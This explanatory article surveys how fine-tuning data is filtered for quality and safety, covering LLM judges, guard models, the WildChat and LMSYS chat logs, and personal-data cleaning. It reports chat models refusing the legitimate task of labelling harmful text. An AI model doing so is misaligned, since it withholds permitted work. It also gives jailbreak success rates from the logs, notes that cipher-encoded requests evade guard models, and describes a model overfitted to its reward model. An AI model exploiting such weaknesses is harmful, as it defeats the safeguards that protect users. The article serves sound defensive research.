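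One reason is that a random sample keeps the variety of the original pool, while the top-ranked examples may not. Djuhera and colleagues saw this when they kept only the best-rated examples from a sample of Tulu 3 and SmolTalk. Requests for information fell to 12% of the data, compared with 25% in Tulu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk, and the larger of their two models did worse at coding than when trained on either unfiltered sample. They then added 3,000 examples from the depleted categories, using slightly lower rating thresholds. The coding score on HumanEval rose from 48.8 to 51.2, a gain of only about four of the test's 164 problems.

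Applying this recipe to the full datasets produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. The larger model averaged 51.6 across 14 benchmarks when trained on TuluTalk, 51.4 on SmolTalk and 50.3 on Tulu 3. TuluTalk's main benefit was that the model performed about as well as it did with SmolTalk, using 27% less data.

Another way to protect variety is to choose only some of the data by score. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) describes choosing half the examples from the top of the ranking and half at random. This mix did better than using only the top examples in three of five instruction-tuning experiments. Liang and colleagues write that developers typically don't select examples at all, but train on the whole dataset once they have prepared it.

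### User votes

Conversation logs sometimes include user votes, which might serve as a quality score. Zheng and colleagues made two training sets from LMSYS-Chat-1M. "HighQuality" has 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and "Upvote" has 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen by user votes. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The HighQuality version scored higher on both MT-Bench (6.03 versus 5.86) and MMLU (47.7 versus 45.0).

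This suggests that votes can't make up for weaker answers. A vote on a site where users compare two models shows only which answer the user preferred, and both may be bad. But the experiment doesn't show that votes are useless, because HighQuality's answers came from stronger models and also contained far more text, 33 million tokens against 19 million. To measure what the votes added, Zheng and colleagues would have needed a third set of answers, chosen at random from the same open models.

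### How judges go wrong

Many judges favour longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing. This makes the results from Liu and colleagues harder to interpret, because GPT-4 marked the tests. Models trained on the longest answers may have improved, or they may only have learned to write at a length that GPT-4 scores highly. Judges can also favour text in their own style. If the same model filters the data and marks the final test, its biases affect both, and the filter will appear to work better than it does.

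Style can even outweigh correctness when a model judges answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* had GPT-4o compare answers to school mathematics problems from a LIMA-style model and a model trained on mathematics. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-style answers more often, although many of them were wrong. The human comparisons in *AlpaGasus* and *From Quantity to Quality* are therefore stronger evidence than the GPT-4 results in those papers, although the human comparisons are small.

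Scores are also coarse. ChatGPT graded Alpaca in half-point steps. Lowering the threshold from 4.5 to 4.0 increased the number of examples kept from about 9,000 to 39,000, so roughly 30,000 examples, more than half the dataset, scored 4.0. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave most examples similar scores, so they had it rank six versions of an example side by side.

Having a judge mark the same example several times reduces random noise. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* describes this method for a model that Writer trained to carry out tasks with software tools. A judge marked each attempt three times, and the majority mark was used. Two models then decided together whether to keep, rewrite or remove the attempt. Writer also tried a stricter filter that kept only 37% of the examples, but did not use it for the final model. Repetition can't correct a consistent preference, so a judge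 that favours long answers will probably favour them all three times.

### Do quality filters change safety?

Djuhera and colleagues labelled every example for both safety and quality and found almost no correlation between the two. A quality filter would therefore be a poor way to find unsafe examples in these datasets. However, 97% of Tulu 3 and 99% of SmolTalk were labelled safe, so there were few unsafe examples in which to detect a pattern. The relationship could differ in a raw conversation log.

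A quality filter could also make a model less safe by removing refusals. LIMA's training data had only 13 examples of fully or partly refusing a harmful request, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, including six of the ten with malicious intent. A filter as strict as the one in *AlpaGasus*, which kept 18% of its data, would leave two or three of those 13 examples if refusals scored about as well as the other examples.

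Refusals of harmful requests could easily score worse than harmful answers. The judge for Palmyra x6 gives a refusal zero, the same as a wrong answer, which makes sense for the tasks it scores because the model is supposed to do them. For harmful requests, filtering with the same rubric would remove every refusal and keep the competent harmful answers. The main tests of AlpaGasus, DEITA and TuluTalk measured helpfulness, knowledge and skills, so they would not have revealed such a loss. Developers can avoid it by scoring safety examples separately, with a rubric that counts a good refusal as a good answer.

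## How does a filter decide that an example is unsafe?

A quality score is little help in telling whether an example is harmful, so developers screen for safety separately, using word lists, toxicity classifiers, guard models and model judges. Two invented requests help to compare these methods. In one, a user innocently asks how to tell the sex of a kitten. In the other, a user who is almost certainly planning a fraud wants a courteous letter in which a bank asks an elderly customer to confirm her PIN.

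### Word lists

A word-list filter flags any text that contains a listed word. It takes very little computing power, and the matching word shows why each text was flagged. But the filter ignores context. C4, a widely used collection of web text, was filtered with a list from the stock-photo company Shutterstock that includes the word "sex". That list would flag the kitten example because of that word and pass the bank letter, which contains no listed word.

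Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, checked which entries matched most often in samples of web pages. The top five from the Shutterstock list were all words for sex, nudity or body parts. The top five from a second list, based on the hate-speech database HateBase, included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", so that list would match a page about abolition or a wedding announcement.

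### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that a text is toxic, after being trained on comments that people labelled as insulting, threatening or obscene. Detoxify is a free classifier that developers can run themselves, and Perspective API is an online service from Google. Both would probably pass the kitten example, because they take the surrounding words into account, and the bank letter, because it is polite.

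The developer still has to pick a threshold. Zhao and colleagues used a Detoxify score of 0.1 to flag WildChat messages, while Stranisci and Hardmeier used a Perspective score of 0.8 to flag web text. Scores from the two tools are not directly comparable, but a threshold as low as 0.1 catches more toxic messages than a higher Detoxify threshold would, and also flags more harmless ones.

### Moderation services and guard models

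Moderation services sort harm into categories. OpenAI's, for example, gives each message separate scores for categories such as sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm, so a developer can set a different threshold for each.

A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023. It reads a request, or a request and its answer, along with a list of harm categories, and writes "safe", or "unsafe" and the category. The Allen Institute's WildGuard also reports whether the answer is a refusal. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third verdict, "controversial", for cases that depend on the developer's policy. A good guard model should pass the kitten example and flag the bank letter as fraud.

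Guard models also have thresholds. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes one that flags a request at a probability of 0.5 but an answer only at 0.8.

Most guard models give their verdict as a single predicted token. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages shortcuts, because the model only has to find some feature that separates the "safe" and "unsafe" labels. In a request for a fictional character's credit card details, guard models rated harm as almost certain once the words "credit card details" appeared, and moving the phrase within the sentence could reverse the verdict.

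Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, instead estimates how likely the text would be under each label:

*s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)*

If *s* is positive, the model flags the text. Suppose the two logarithms are −40 and −42. Then *s* is 2, and if safe and unsafe texts are equally common, the probability that the text is unsafe is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. Every word contributes to the score, so one alarming phrase should matter less.

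A filter often has to read the request along with the answer, because an answer like "Yes, twice a day with food" can't be judged alone. But the request can also distort the verdict on the answer. When Lek and colleagues tested for this, the request changed the verdict in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other guard models, and in 6% for LLaDA-Guard. This is a serious fault in a filter for training data, because if a harmful request makes the guard model flag a polite refusal, the developer may delete the examples that teach the model to refuse.

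*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard model of the same name that detects refusals separately and has a rule to label them safe.

### Model judges with a safety rubric

Models that score examples for quality can also label them as safe or unsafe if given a safety rubric. Developers can then change their policy by editing the rubric instead of training a new classifier, but running a large model on every example takes a lot of compute.

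An early test, from 2023, comes from Zheng and colleagues. They selected 110 difficult messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 25 of them harmless, and labelled them by hand. They then asked several models to sort the messages into five categories of harm. The measure was F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

A filter with a precision of 68% and a recall of 80% has an F1 of 0.74. These are the scores when the models saw a description of the categories but no worked example:

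| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned for moderation | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.36 |
| Vicuna-7B, not fine-tuned | 0.35 |
| Claude 2 | 0.32 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.00 |

Vicuna's score nearly doubled after fine-tuning on about 5,000 flagged messages, 1,000 ordinary ones and explanations written by GPT-4. With one worked example in the prompt, the fine-tuned model scored 0.70 and GPT-4 scored 0.69. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI's service because the team picked messages that the service's previous version had missed.

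The two lowest scores came from refusals instead. Llama-2-7B-chat refused nearly every moderation task, and Claude 2 refused some. Their safety training made them avoid harmful text even when the task was to label it. A developer who uses a chat model as a judge has to count refusals separately, or software may record them as "not harmful".

Current judges have more trouble with vague rubrics. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six models 56 exchanges about violence, crime, self-harm and similar topics, and 300 about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. One of the questions was simply whether the answer was safe.

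Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. In English, alpha was 0.60 for the first group and −0.04 for the second. The judges still gave the same label 74% of the time in the second group, mostly because "safe" was common. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the other judges mostly labelled it safe. This is a disagreement about policy, and a rubric with an explicit rule on financial advice might resolve much of it.

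Some inconsistencies would remain even with a clearer rubric. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same answer safe in English and unsafe in Hindi. The reason it gave for the unsafe label was that the Hindi version lacked warnings, but the English version lacked them too.

### How accurate are the best guard models?

No guard model is best on every test. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, from two comparisons in 2026.

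| Guard model | Parameters | Requests, *TRACE* | Answers, *TRACE* | Requests, Zaratiana and colleagues | Answers, Zaratiana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 7 or 8 billion | 91.2 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 69.3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 88.3 | 86.1 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.4 | 83.6 | 88.7 | 84.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 87.0 | 81.4 | – | – |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 86.4 | 69.9 | 88.0 | 82.4 |
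| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | – | – | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 66.5 | 62.9 | 82.5 | 70.8 |

PolyGuard leads on requests in both comparisons but does poorly on answers in one of them. Qwen3Guard is the most consistent. Size matters little, since GLiGuard nearly matches models more than 20 times larger. The first Llama Guard was much weaker than any of the leaders. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that the first Llama Guard missed an average of 40.5% of harmful requests and 58.2% of harmful answers across public tests.

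Some of these results may be too favourable. Zaratiana and colleagues built GLiGuard themselves, and the unsafe requests in *TRACE* come from S-Eval, a dataset that shares several authors with YuFeng-XGuard. Three language models labelled *TRACE* by majority vote, so a guard model scores well partly by agreeing with them.

The high share of unsafe requests in *TRACE*, 57%, is a bigger problem for anyone filtering logs, because precision and F1 depend on that share. PolyGuard missed 9.6% of the unsafe requests and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the safe ones. In a pool of a million requests with 5% unsafe, the same error rates would give about 45,000 correct flags and 87,000 false ones. Precision would be 34%, and F1 would fall from 91% to about 50%.

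Tests on real users' messages also give lower scores. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that an Nvidia guard model had an F1 of 0.87 on requests from Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset, but 0.51 on ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot. Of the 13 guard models that Lek and colleagues tested on ToxicChat, the best reached 0.78.

False alarm rates vary widely between guard models. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a rival guard model, reports that in a test on 72,229 examples in six languages, Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of the harmless ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. Lek and colleagues tested harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 4 let through 93% of them, LLaDA-Guard 88%, Qwen3Guard 80% and WildGuard 77%. Llama Guard 4 therefore wrongly removes the smallest share of harmless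 text, but its low F1 scores show that it also misses more of the harmful text.

Filters are also more reliable at judging whether an example is unsafe than at naming its category. In *TRACE*, gpt-oss-safeguard was best at naming the category of an unsafe request, with an F1 of 62%, while PolyGuard scored only 17%. A developer who keeps some categories as negative examples and deletes others would therefore keep or delete many examples by mistake.

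Disguised text is even harder to classify. When attackers had hidden the original request in a cipher or another encoding, F1 on the answers fell to 35% for YuFeng-XGuard and 30% for PolyGuard. Guard models also have trouble with the reasoning that comes before a final answer. The 18 models in *TRACE* averaged 66% on this reasoning, compared with 76% on requests and 71% on final answers. Fine-tuning data now often includes such reasoning, which can contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal.

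### When two filters disagree

Two filters may flag largely different messages. In WildChat, Detoxify flagged 8.12% of users' messages and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.05%. At least one of them flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues read some of the messages that only one filter had flagged and found that most were toxic.

The two filters gave the same verdict on about 93% of messages, which sounds impressive. However, two filters that flagged messages at random at the same rates would agree on about 87%, because nearly all messages pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

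*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

For WildChat this comes to (0.933 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.49. A value of 1 would be perfect agreement.

Newer filters also disagree. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 14% of answers, Google's ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Agreement (kappa) was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs. Filters that flag similar shares of examples can therefore differ widely in which ones they remove. Among four older classifiers in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026), kappa was below 0.20 for most pairs.

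A developer with two filters can remove whatever either one flags, which raises recall, or only what both flag, which usually raises precision. Zaratiana and colleagues tested the first approach within one model, GLiGuard. In addition to the requests it classified as unsafe, they flagged any that it assigned to a harm category or a type of jailbreak. This raised F1 from 93.4% to 98.7% on a test of clearly unsafe requests, but lowered it from 73.0% to 66.9% on OpenAI's moderation test, which has more borderline cases.

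### Estimating what both filters missed

The overlap between what two filters flag can also give a rough estimate of the total amount of harmful text. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark a first catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

Let *u* be the share of messages that are truly unsafe. Suppose Detoxify finds a fraction *p* of them, OpenAI's service finds a fraction *q*, and neither raises false alarms. Detoxify then flags *pu* of all messages and OpenAI's service flags *qu*. If the filters' misses are independent, both flag *pqu*. Multiplying the first two shares and dividing by the third leaves *u*:

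*u = (8.12% × 6.05%) / 3.73% ≈ 13.2%*

The two filters together flagged 10.46% of messages, so by this estimate they missed about a fifth of the unsafe ones. Detoxify alone would have found 62% of the unsafe messages, and OpenAI's service alone would have found 46%.

The two filters are probably not independent, because some harmful messages are easier to detect than others. Both filters are likely to catch a slur and miss the bank letter. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose 20% of messages are unsafe, half of them blatant and half subtle, and each filter catches 70% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each filter flags 8% of all messages, and both flag 5%. The formula then gives 12.8% instead of the true 20%.

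If the filters specialise, the estimate can instead be too high. For example, a filter that mostly detects insults will overlap little with one that mostly detects sexual content. But similar filters probably share blind spots. In one scenario in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), two general-purpose model judges agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.80) but not with Llama Guard 3 (kappas 0.24 and 0.28), so it would be a mistake to treat those two judges as independent.

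The assumption of no false alarms is wrong, since the manual checks found that most, but not all, of the single-filter flags were correct. False alarms raise the estimate because they usually add to one filter's total without adding to the overlap. If a fifth of the single-filter flags in WildChat were wrong, the estimate would drop from 13.2% to 10.8%. Detoxify's low threshold makes false alarms more likely.

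The two biases work in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which is larger. The 13% is best treated as a rough guide to the kinds of harm these filters look for, which don't include harm that no reader could see in the text.

### Effects on vulnerable groups

A filter's mistakes may also affect some people more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, found eight types of strategy for keeping out harmful text, and tested seven specific filters. They searched five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each for the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and found an average of about 128,000 mentions per sample.

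They sorted the people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
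| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to popular web pages | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Four of the five harm filters removed clearly more mentions of women than of men from the same background. The fifth, Perspective API, removed very little, and at almost equal rates across the groups. Origin had no consistent effect. The Shutterstock list, for example, removed a smaller share of post-colonial men than of Western men.

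The last two filters, which measure quality, removed more mentions of men. They are poor at detecting harm. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of sentences overall but about 90% of those the harm filters had flagged.

The effect on the data as a whole is small. By the figures in the table, the Shutterstock list reduces women's share of mentions from 21.5% to about 21.2%. The loss is more noticeable in particular subjects. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation, and models were among the most affected post-colonial women. Such filters are often meant to remove pornography, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that this is not necessarily bad. But a list that matches "sex" can't distinguish a pornographic page from an interview with an actor about working conditions.

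The study covers only web pages, and only people famous enough to be in Wikidata. The effect could be worse in chat logs, where users describe their own lives. Someone who asks how to report a racist insult at work may quote the insult, and a filter based on a word list would delete the request.

To reduce the damage, Stranisci and Hardmeier suggest using filters to guide human reviewers instead of deleting text automatically. They also plan to have associations that campaign against discrimination help evaluate the filters. The Dolma team, which built an open pretraining dataset, tested its toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. A developer can also compare removal rates between groups before deleting anything, then send the flagged examples from the worst-affected groups to a guard model that reads the context.

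### What developers disclose about their filters

Outsiders can only check for these problems if developers describe their filters, and many say little. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey found no mention of a strategy for removing harmful text from pretraining data in the reports for ten models or model families, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Other reports are vague. Google's report on Gemma mentions heuristics and classifiers without enough detail to reproduce them, and its report on Gemini refers to filtering based on the company's own policies. Dolma and RefinedWeb, another open dataset, have much fuller documentation. The survey covers reports up to about 2024, so it doesn't show whether the system cards for 2026 models are more detailed.

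Open model reports from 2026 vary in how much detail they give about filtering. The Step 3.5 Flash report describes its fixed rules for harmful content. Corrêa and colleagues give more detail for their Portuguese models, publishing the prompt for their toxicity judge and the training settings and test results of their toxicity classifier. With that prompt, another team could run the same judge on its own data.

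## What do real conversation logs contain, and how are they cleaned?

Companies rarely publish their users' conversations, so most public knowledge of chat logs comes from two collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In both cases, researchers ran free chatbots and kept what people typed.

### Free access in exchange for the conversation

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website that Zheng and colleagues ran from April to August 2023. Visitors could talk to any of 25 models, or compare two side by side, without paying or registering. To use the site, they had to accept terms that let the team release their conversations. The million conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses, which is only a rough count of people because one person can use several addresses and an office can share one.

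Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat by offering free use of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Its million conversations came from 204,736 IP addresses. *AI Fiction in the Wild*, a 2026 study of WildChat's stories, explains that users had to consent twice, the second time in a pop-up that directly asked them to agree to the publication or sharing of their data. People are more likely to notice such a pop-up than a clause in the terms of use, but neither form of consent covers third parties, such as a colleague whose email the user pastes in.

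Both teams kept unsafe conversations so that researchers could study them, and tagged the messages with results from OpenAI's moderation service. Anyone who trains on the full logs therefore has to decide what to remove. Because access was anonymous, anyone could add to the logs, including people who might want to plant conversations in future training data.

### Who the users were

Zheng and colleagues write that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. WildChat may also have attracted people who wanted to avoid a ban from OpenAI. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trust No Bot* that users could request erotica or attempt jailbreaks there without that risk, because OpenAI would not see their own addresses.

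In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared the later WildChat-4.8M with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By the end of the period they studied, 55% of WildChat conversations and 12% of Copilot conversations were requests to generate text. Simple factual questions made up 17% of WildChat and 49% of Copilot. Some of this gap probably exists because Copilot is linked to a search engine, where people go to look things up. But WildChat's users also had more in common with Copilot's most active users than with its occasional ones.

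A few IP addresses account for much of WildChat. To exclude shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped addresses with more than 161 conversations or with links to more than three countries, states or languages. This removed fewer than 0.2% of the addresses but about a fifth of the conversations. They also set aside everything from September 2024 onwards because that data had huge spikes of identical templates for tasks such as translation, apparently from people using the free chatbot to process text in bulk.

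Heavy users can change which task appears most common in a log. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the most common task was writing stories, but it changed to explaining something when they sampled only one conversation per address.

### How much of a log is unsafe

Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation service to compare WildChat with other collections:

| Collection | Origin of the requests | User messages flagged |
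|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Written by a model | 0.01% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Log of a free website | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Log of a free chatbot | 6.05% |

The LMSYS-Chat-1M figure is approximate because it comes from a sample of 1,000 examples. ShareGPT and WildChat both contain real conversations with OpenAI's models, but the rate in WildChat is almost 40 times higher. ShareGPT probably understates how often ordinary users write something unsafe, because people seldom share conversations that would embarrass them. WildChat's users are anonymous, so it probably overstates how often this happens.

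Most of the flagged text is sexual. In WildChat, 88.5% of flagged user messages were in that category, so only about 0.7% of all user messages were flagged solely for something else. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the service flagged 54,427 conversations, of which 62% contained sexual content, 39% harassment, 17% violence, 7% hate and 2% self-harm. Some fell into several categories. None of these categories covers fraud or hacking, so the tags do little to help a developer find such requests. Different filters would also flag different messages.

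The 1.54 million toxic conversations in WildChat-4.8M make up roughly a third of the collection. This share isn't directly comparable with the 6.05% above, because a conversation contains several messages, any of which a filter might flag. According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), the public release leaves out the toxic conversations. It therefore lacks much of the log's unsafe content, along with any harmless conversations that the filter removed by mistake.

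### Jailbreaks in the logs

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks copied from the web had success rates of 16% to 71%. These rates are for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of 2023 and 2024, so they don't apply to current models.

Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the moderation service flagged anything the user wrote, and as a success if it also flagged a reply. They separately gave several models the same 50 jailbreaks from the log. The middle column shows percentages calculated from their counts.

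| Model | Attempts in the log | Success rate in the log | Success rate on the same 50 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 15,925 | 85% | 66% |
| Alpaca-13B | 3,043 | 69% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 175 | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 368 | 30% | 34% |
| Claude 2 | 78 | 23% | 18% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 831 | 6% | 16% |

The last column compares the models more fairly, because in the log each model had different users and requests. With only 50 jailbreaks, though, each one changes the result by two percentage points. In both columns, the two models without safety training, Vicuna and Alpaca, did worst.

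*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) applied a similar definition to 2.2 million conversations from six collections. About 5% contained a toxic user message, and a third of those also contained a toxic reply. In WildChat, replies became less toxic in June 2023, while users' messages stayed about as toxic as before. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop in toxic replies to updates to OpenAI's models.

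They also report that jailbreaks were no more complex than ordinary conversations, on measures such as vocabulary and readability, and conclude that users rarely invent sophisticated attacks. However, their definition of a jailbreak ignores what the user was trying to do. It counts swearing at the chatbot and getting a polite reply as a failed jailbreak, but leaves out a polite request for a scam letter, even if the model writes the letter. The finding therefore describes toxic conversations, and is much weaker evidence about deliberate attempts to get around a model's training.

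### Taking out personal data

Suppose a user writes: "I'm Priya Nair, 07700 900123. Write to Dr Lund at the Ashdown clinic and say my epilepsy is worse."

To remove the personal data, software first uses rules to find anything with a regular format, such as the phone number, an email address or a card number. Names have no regular format, so a named-entity recognition model uses the surrounding words to label people, places and organisations. It should find Priya Nair and Dr Lund, and perhaps the clinic. The software then deletes each match or replaces it with a neutral label. Finally, it replaces the user's IP address with a hash, the same kind of short code that deduplication uses. WildChat also includes each user's country and state.

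Zhao and colleagues cleaned the WildChat text this way. Zheng and colleagues instead tried to remove every conversation that contained personal data, which loses more text but leaves no partly edited messages.

Automated cleaning misses a lot of personal data. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a second detector on a sample of WildChat conversations that had already been through the first, and it flagged personal data in more than 70% of the queries. That figure overstates the danger, because most matches were names of people and organisations, and some of the people may have been fictional characters. The detector also mislabelled programming terms as web addresses.

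Rarer matches were more worrying. Almost all the email and street addresses were correctly labelled, and many belonged to real people. One match was a real passport number. None of the supposed bank account numbers were genuine, but most were access keys for online services, which a thief could also use. Personal data appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, so a developer can't look for it only in conversations that are obviously personal.

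Some sensitive messages contain no identifiers. Almost 15% of the queries touched on subjects such as sexual preferences or drug use, which a detector for names and numbers would miss. In the invented example, the mention of epilepsy would remain after all the cleaning. Mireshghallah and colleagues told WildChat's creators about the sensitive examples they found, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that the creators then took steps to remove more.

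Hashing keeps a user's conversations linked, because the same address always produces the same code. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, used these links to follow 7,955 users through about 140,000 conversations and study how people form habits. Anyone who recognised a user from one conversation could use the same links to read the others. A hash may also fail to hide the address. The older type of IP address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match unless the developer added a secret value before hashing.

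### Training on the logs

In an early test of whether a raw log could make useful training data, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on WildChat. The resulting model, WildLlama, scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues had measured 6.27 for Meta's chat version of Llama 2 at that size, and 6.17 for a Vicuna model trained on ShareGPT. These results suggest that a raw log could compete with the fine-tuning data of 2023, but the differences are small and the scores come from separate papers, so they don't establish that WildChat was better. MT-Bench doesn't test safety, so the score doesn't show how the toxic conversations affected the model.

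The answers in these logs are more outdated than the requests. Almost half the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with Vicuna-13B, a weak model by current standards. Zheng and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could keep the prompts and have other models write new answers. The Olmo 3 team did this by having DeepSeek R1 answer WildChat requests. NYU DICE Lab has published versions of WildChat with answers from many open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B.

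Replacing the logged replies with new answers removes weak or harmful replies, but leaves any personal data in the users' requests. It also causes problems in longer conversations, because each follow-up message responds to the previous answer. For example, "Shorter, and lose the joke about the dog" makes no sense if the new answer has no joke.

The users' messages need cleaning too. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes the rules one project applied to WildChat-4.8M. The project removed conversations whose first message appeared word for word at least 50 times or had another heavily repeated opening. It also removed first messages containing labels for different speakers, a sign that the user had pasted in an earlier conversation or a set of worked examples. Finally, it removed any mention of four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature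 Club*, because one prolific user had filled the log with them. Two of the characters are called Monika and Yuri, so a simple search for the names would also remove requests about real people.

Developers can also train on the users' messages instead of the answers. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a model to imitate WildChat users, then trained an assistant through conversations with it. In a study with 283 participants, people preferred this assistant to the original 58% of the time. They preferred an assistant trained with an ordinary model told to play a user to the original only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Real users are less predictable than a model playing one, so removing every confused or badly written message would make the logs less useful for this kind of training.

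### How companies use their own logs

Companies can also train on the conversations in their own products. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, but typically excluded those of business customers. Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in its chatbot. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats.

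Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Other companies may do the same without mentioning it in their policies. Google and OpenAI disclosed that people may review chats, and Google warned users not to enter anything confidential.

During the study, Anthropic ended its policy of training on consumer chats only if the user opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users of its Free, Pro and Max plans until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training. If they allow it, the company keeps new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days. Users can change the setting later, and Anthropic won't use deleted conversations for future training. It uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Anthropic presents the change as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues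 classify it as training by default with an opt-out.

The policy that took effect on 12 January 2026 kept this arrangement, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' terms. Even if a user opts out, Anthropic may still train on conversations flagged for safety review and on feedback that users submit. Users therefore can't necessarily withhold harmful conversations, which are the most useful kind for training a safety classifier.

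Policies give little detail about how a company turns chats into training data. Meta has published a fuller account for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model, and user conversations with each released version helped train later ones.

Safety classifiers screen the conversations, and a mixture of rules and models checks them for identifying details, before anything reaches human annotators or training. Next, the team computes embeddings, clusters the conversations and drops prompts that are too similar. It then adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the examples come from the start of a conversation and no character accounts for more than 3%.

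Annotators compare or rewrite replies, and Meta trains a reward model on their choices. Meta also keeps many users' prompts but replaces the answers. For each prompt, a model generates several new replies, and the reward model picks the best one if it scores above a threshold. The team adds separate safety data during fine-tuning. Before release, each version must pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. In the live product, filters block unsafe prompts and replies.

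The main goal was to get people to use the characters more, and seven of the eight versions released after launch did so. The exception, version 12, was overfitted to the reward model, which scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user conversations but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. Among real users, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

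Nie and colleagues also report that instruction violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, but this measures whether a character followed its instructions, not safety. They give no precision or recall for their safety and privacy filters, so outsiders can't estimate how much harmful or personal text reached the training data.

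## Where do harmful and jailbreak examples for safety training come from?

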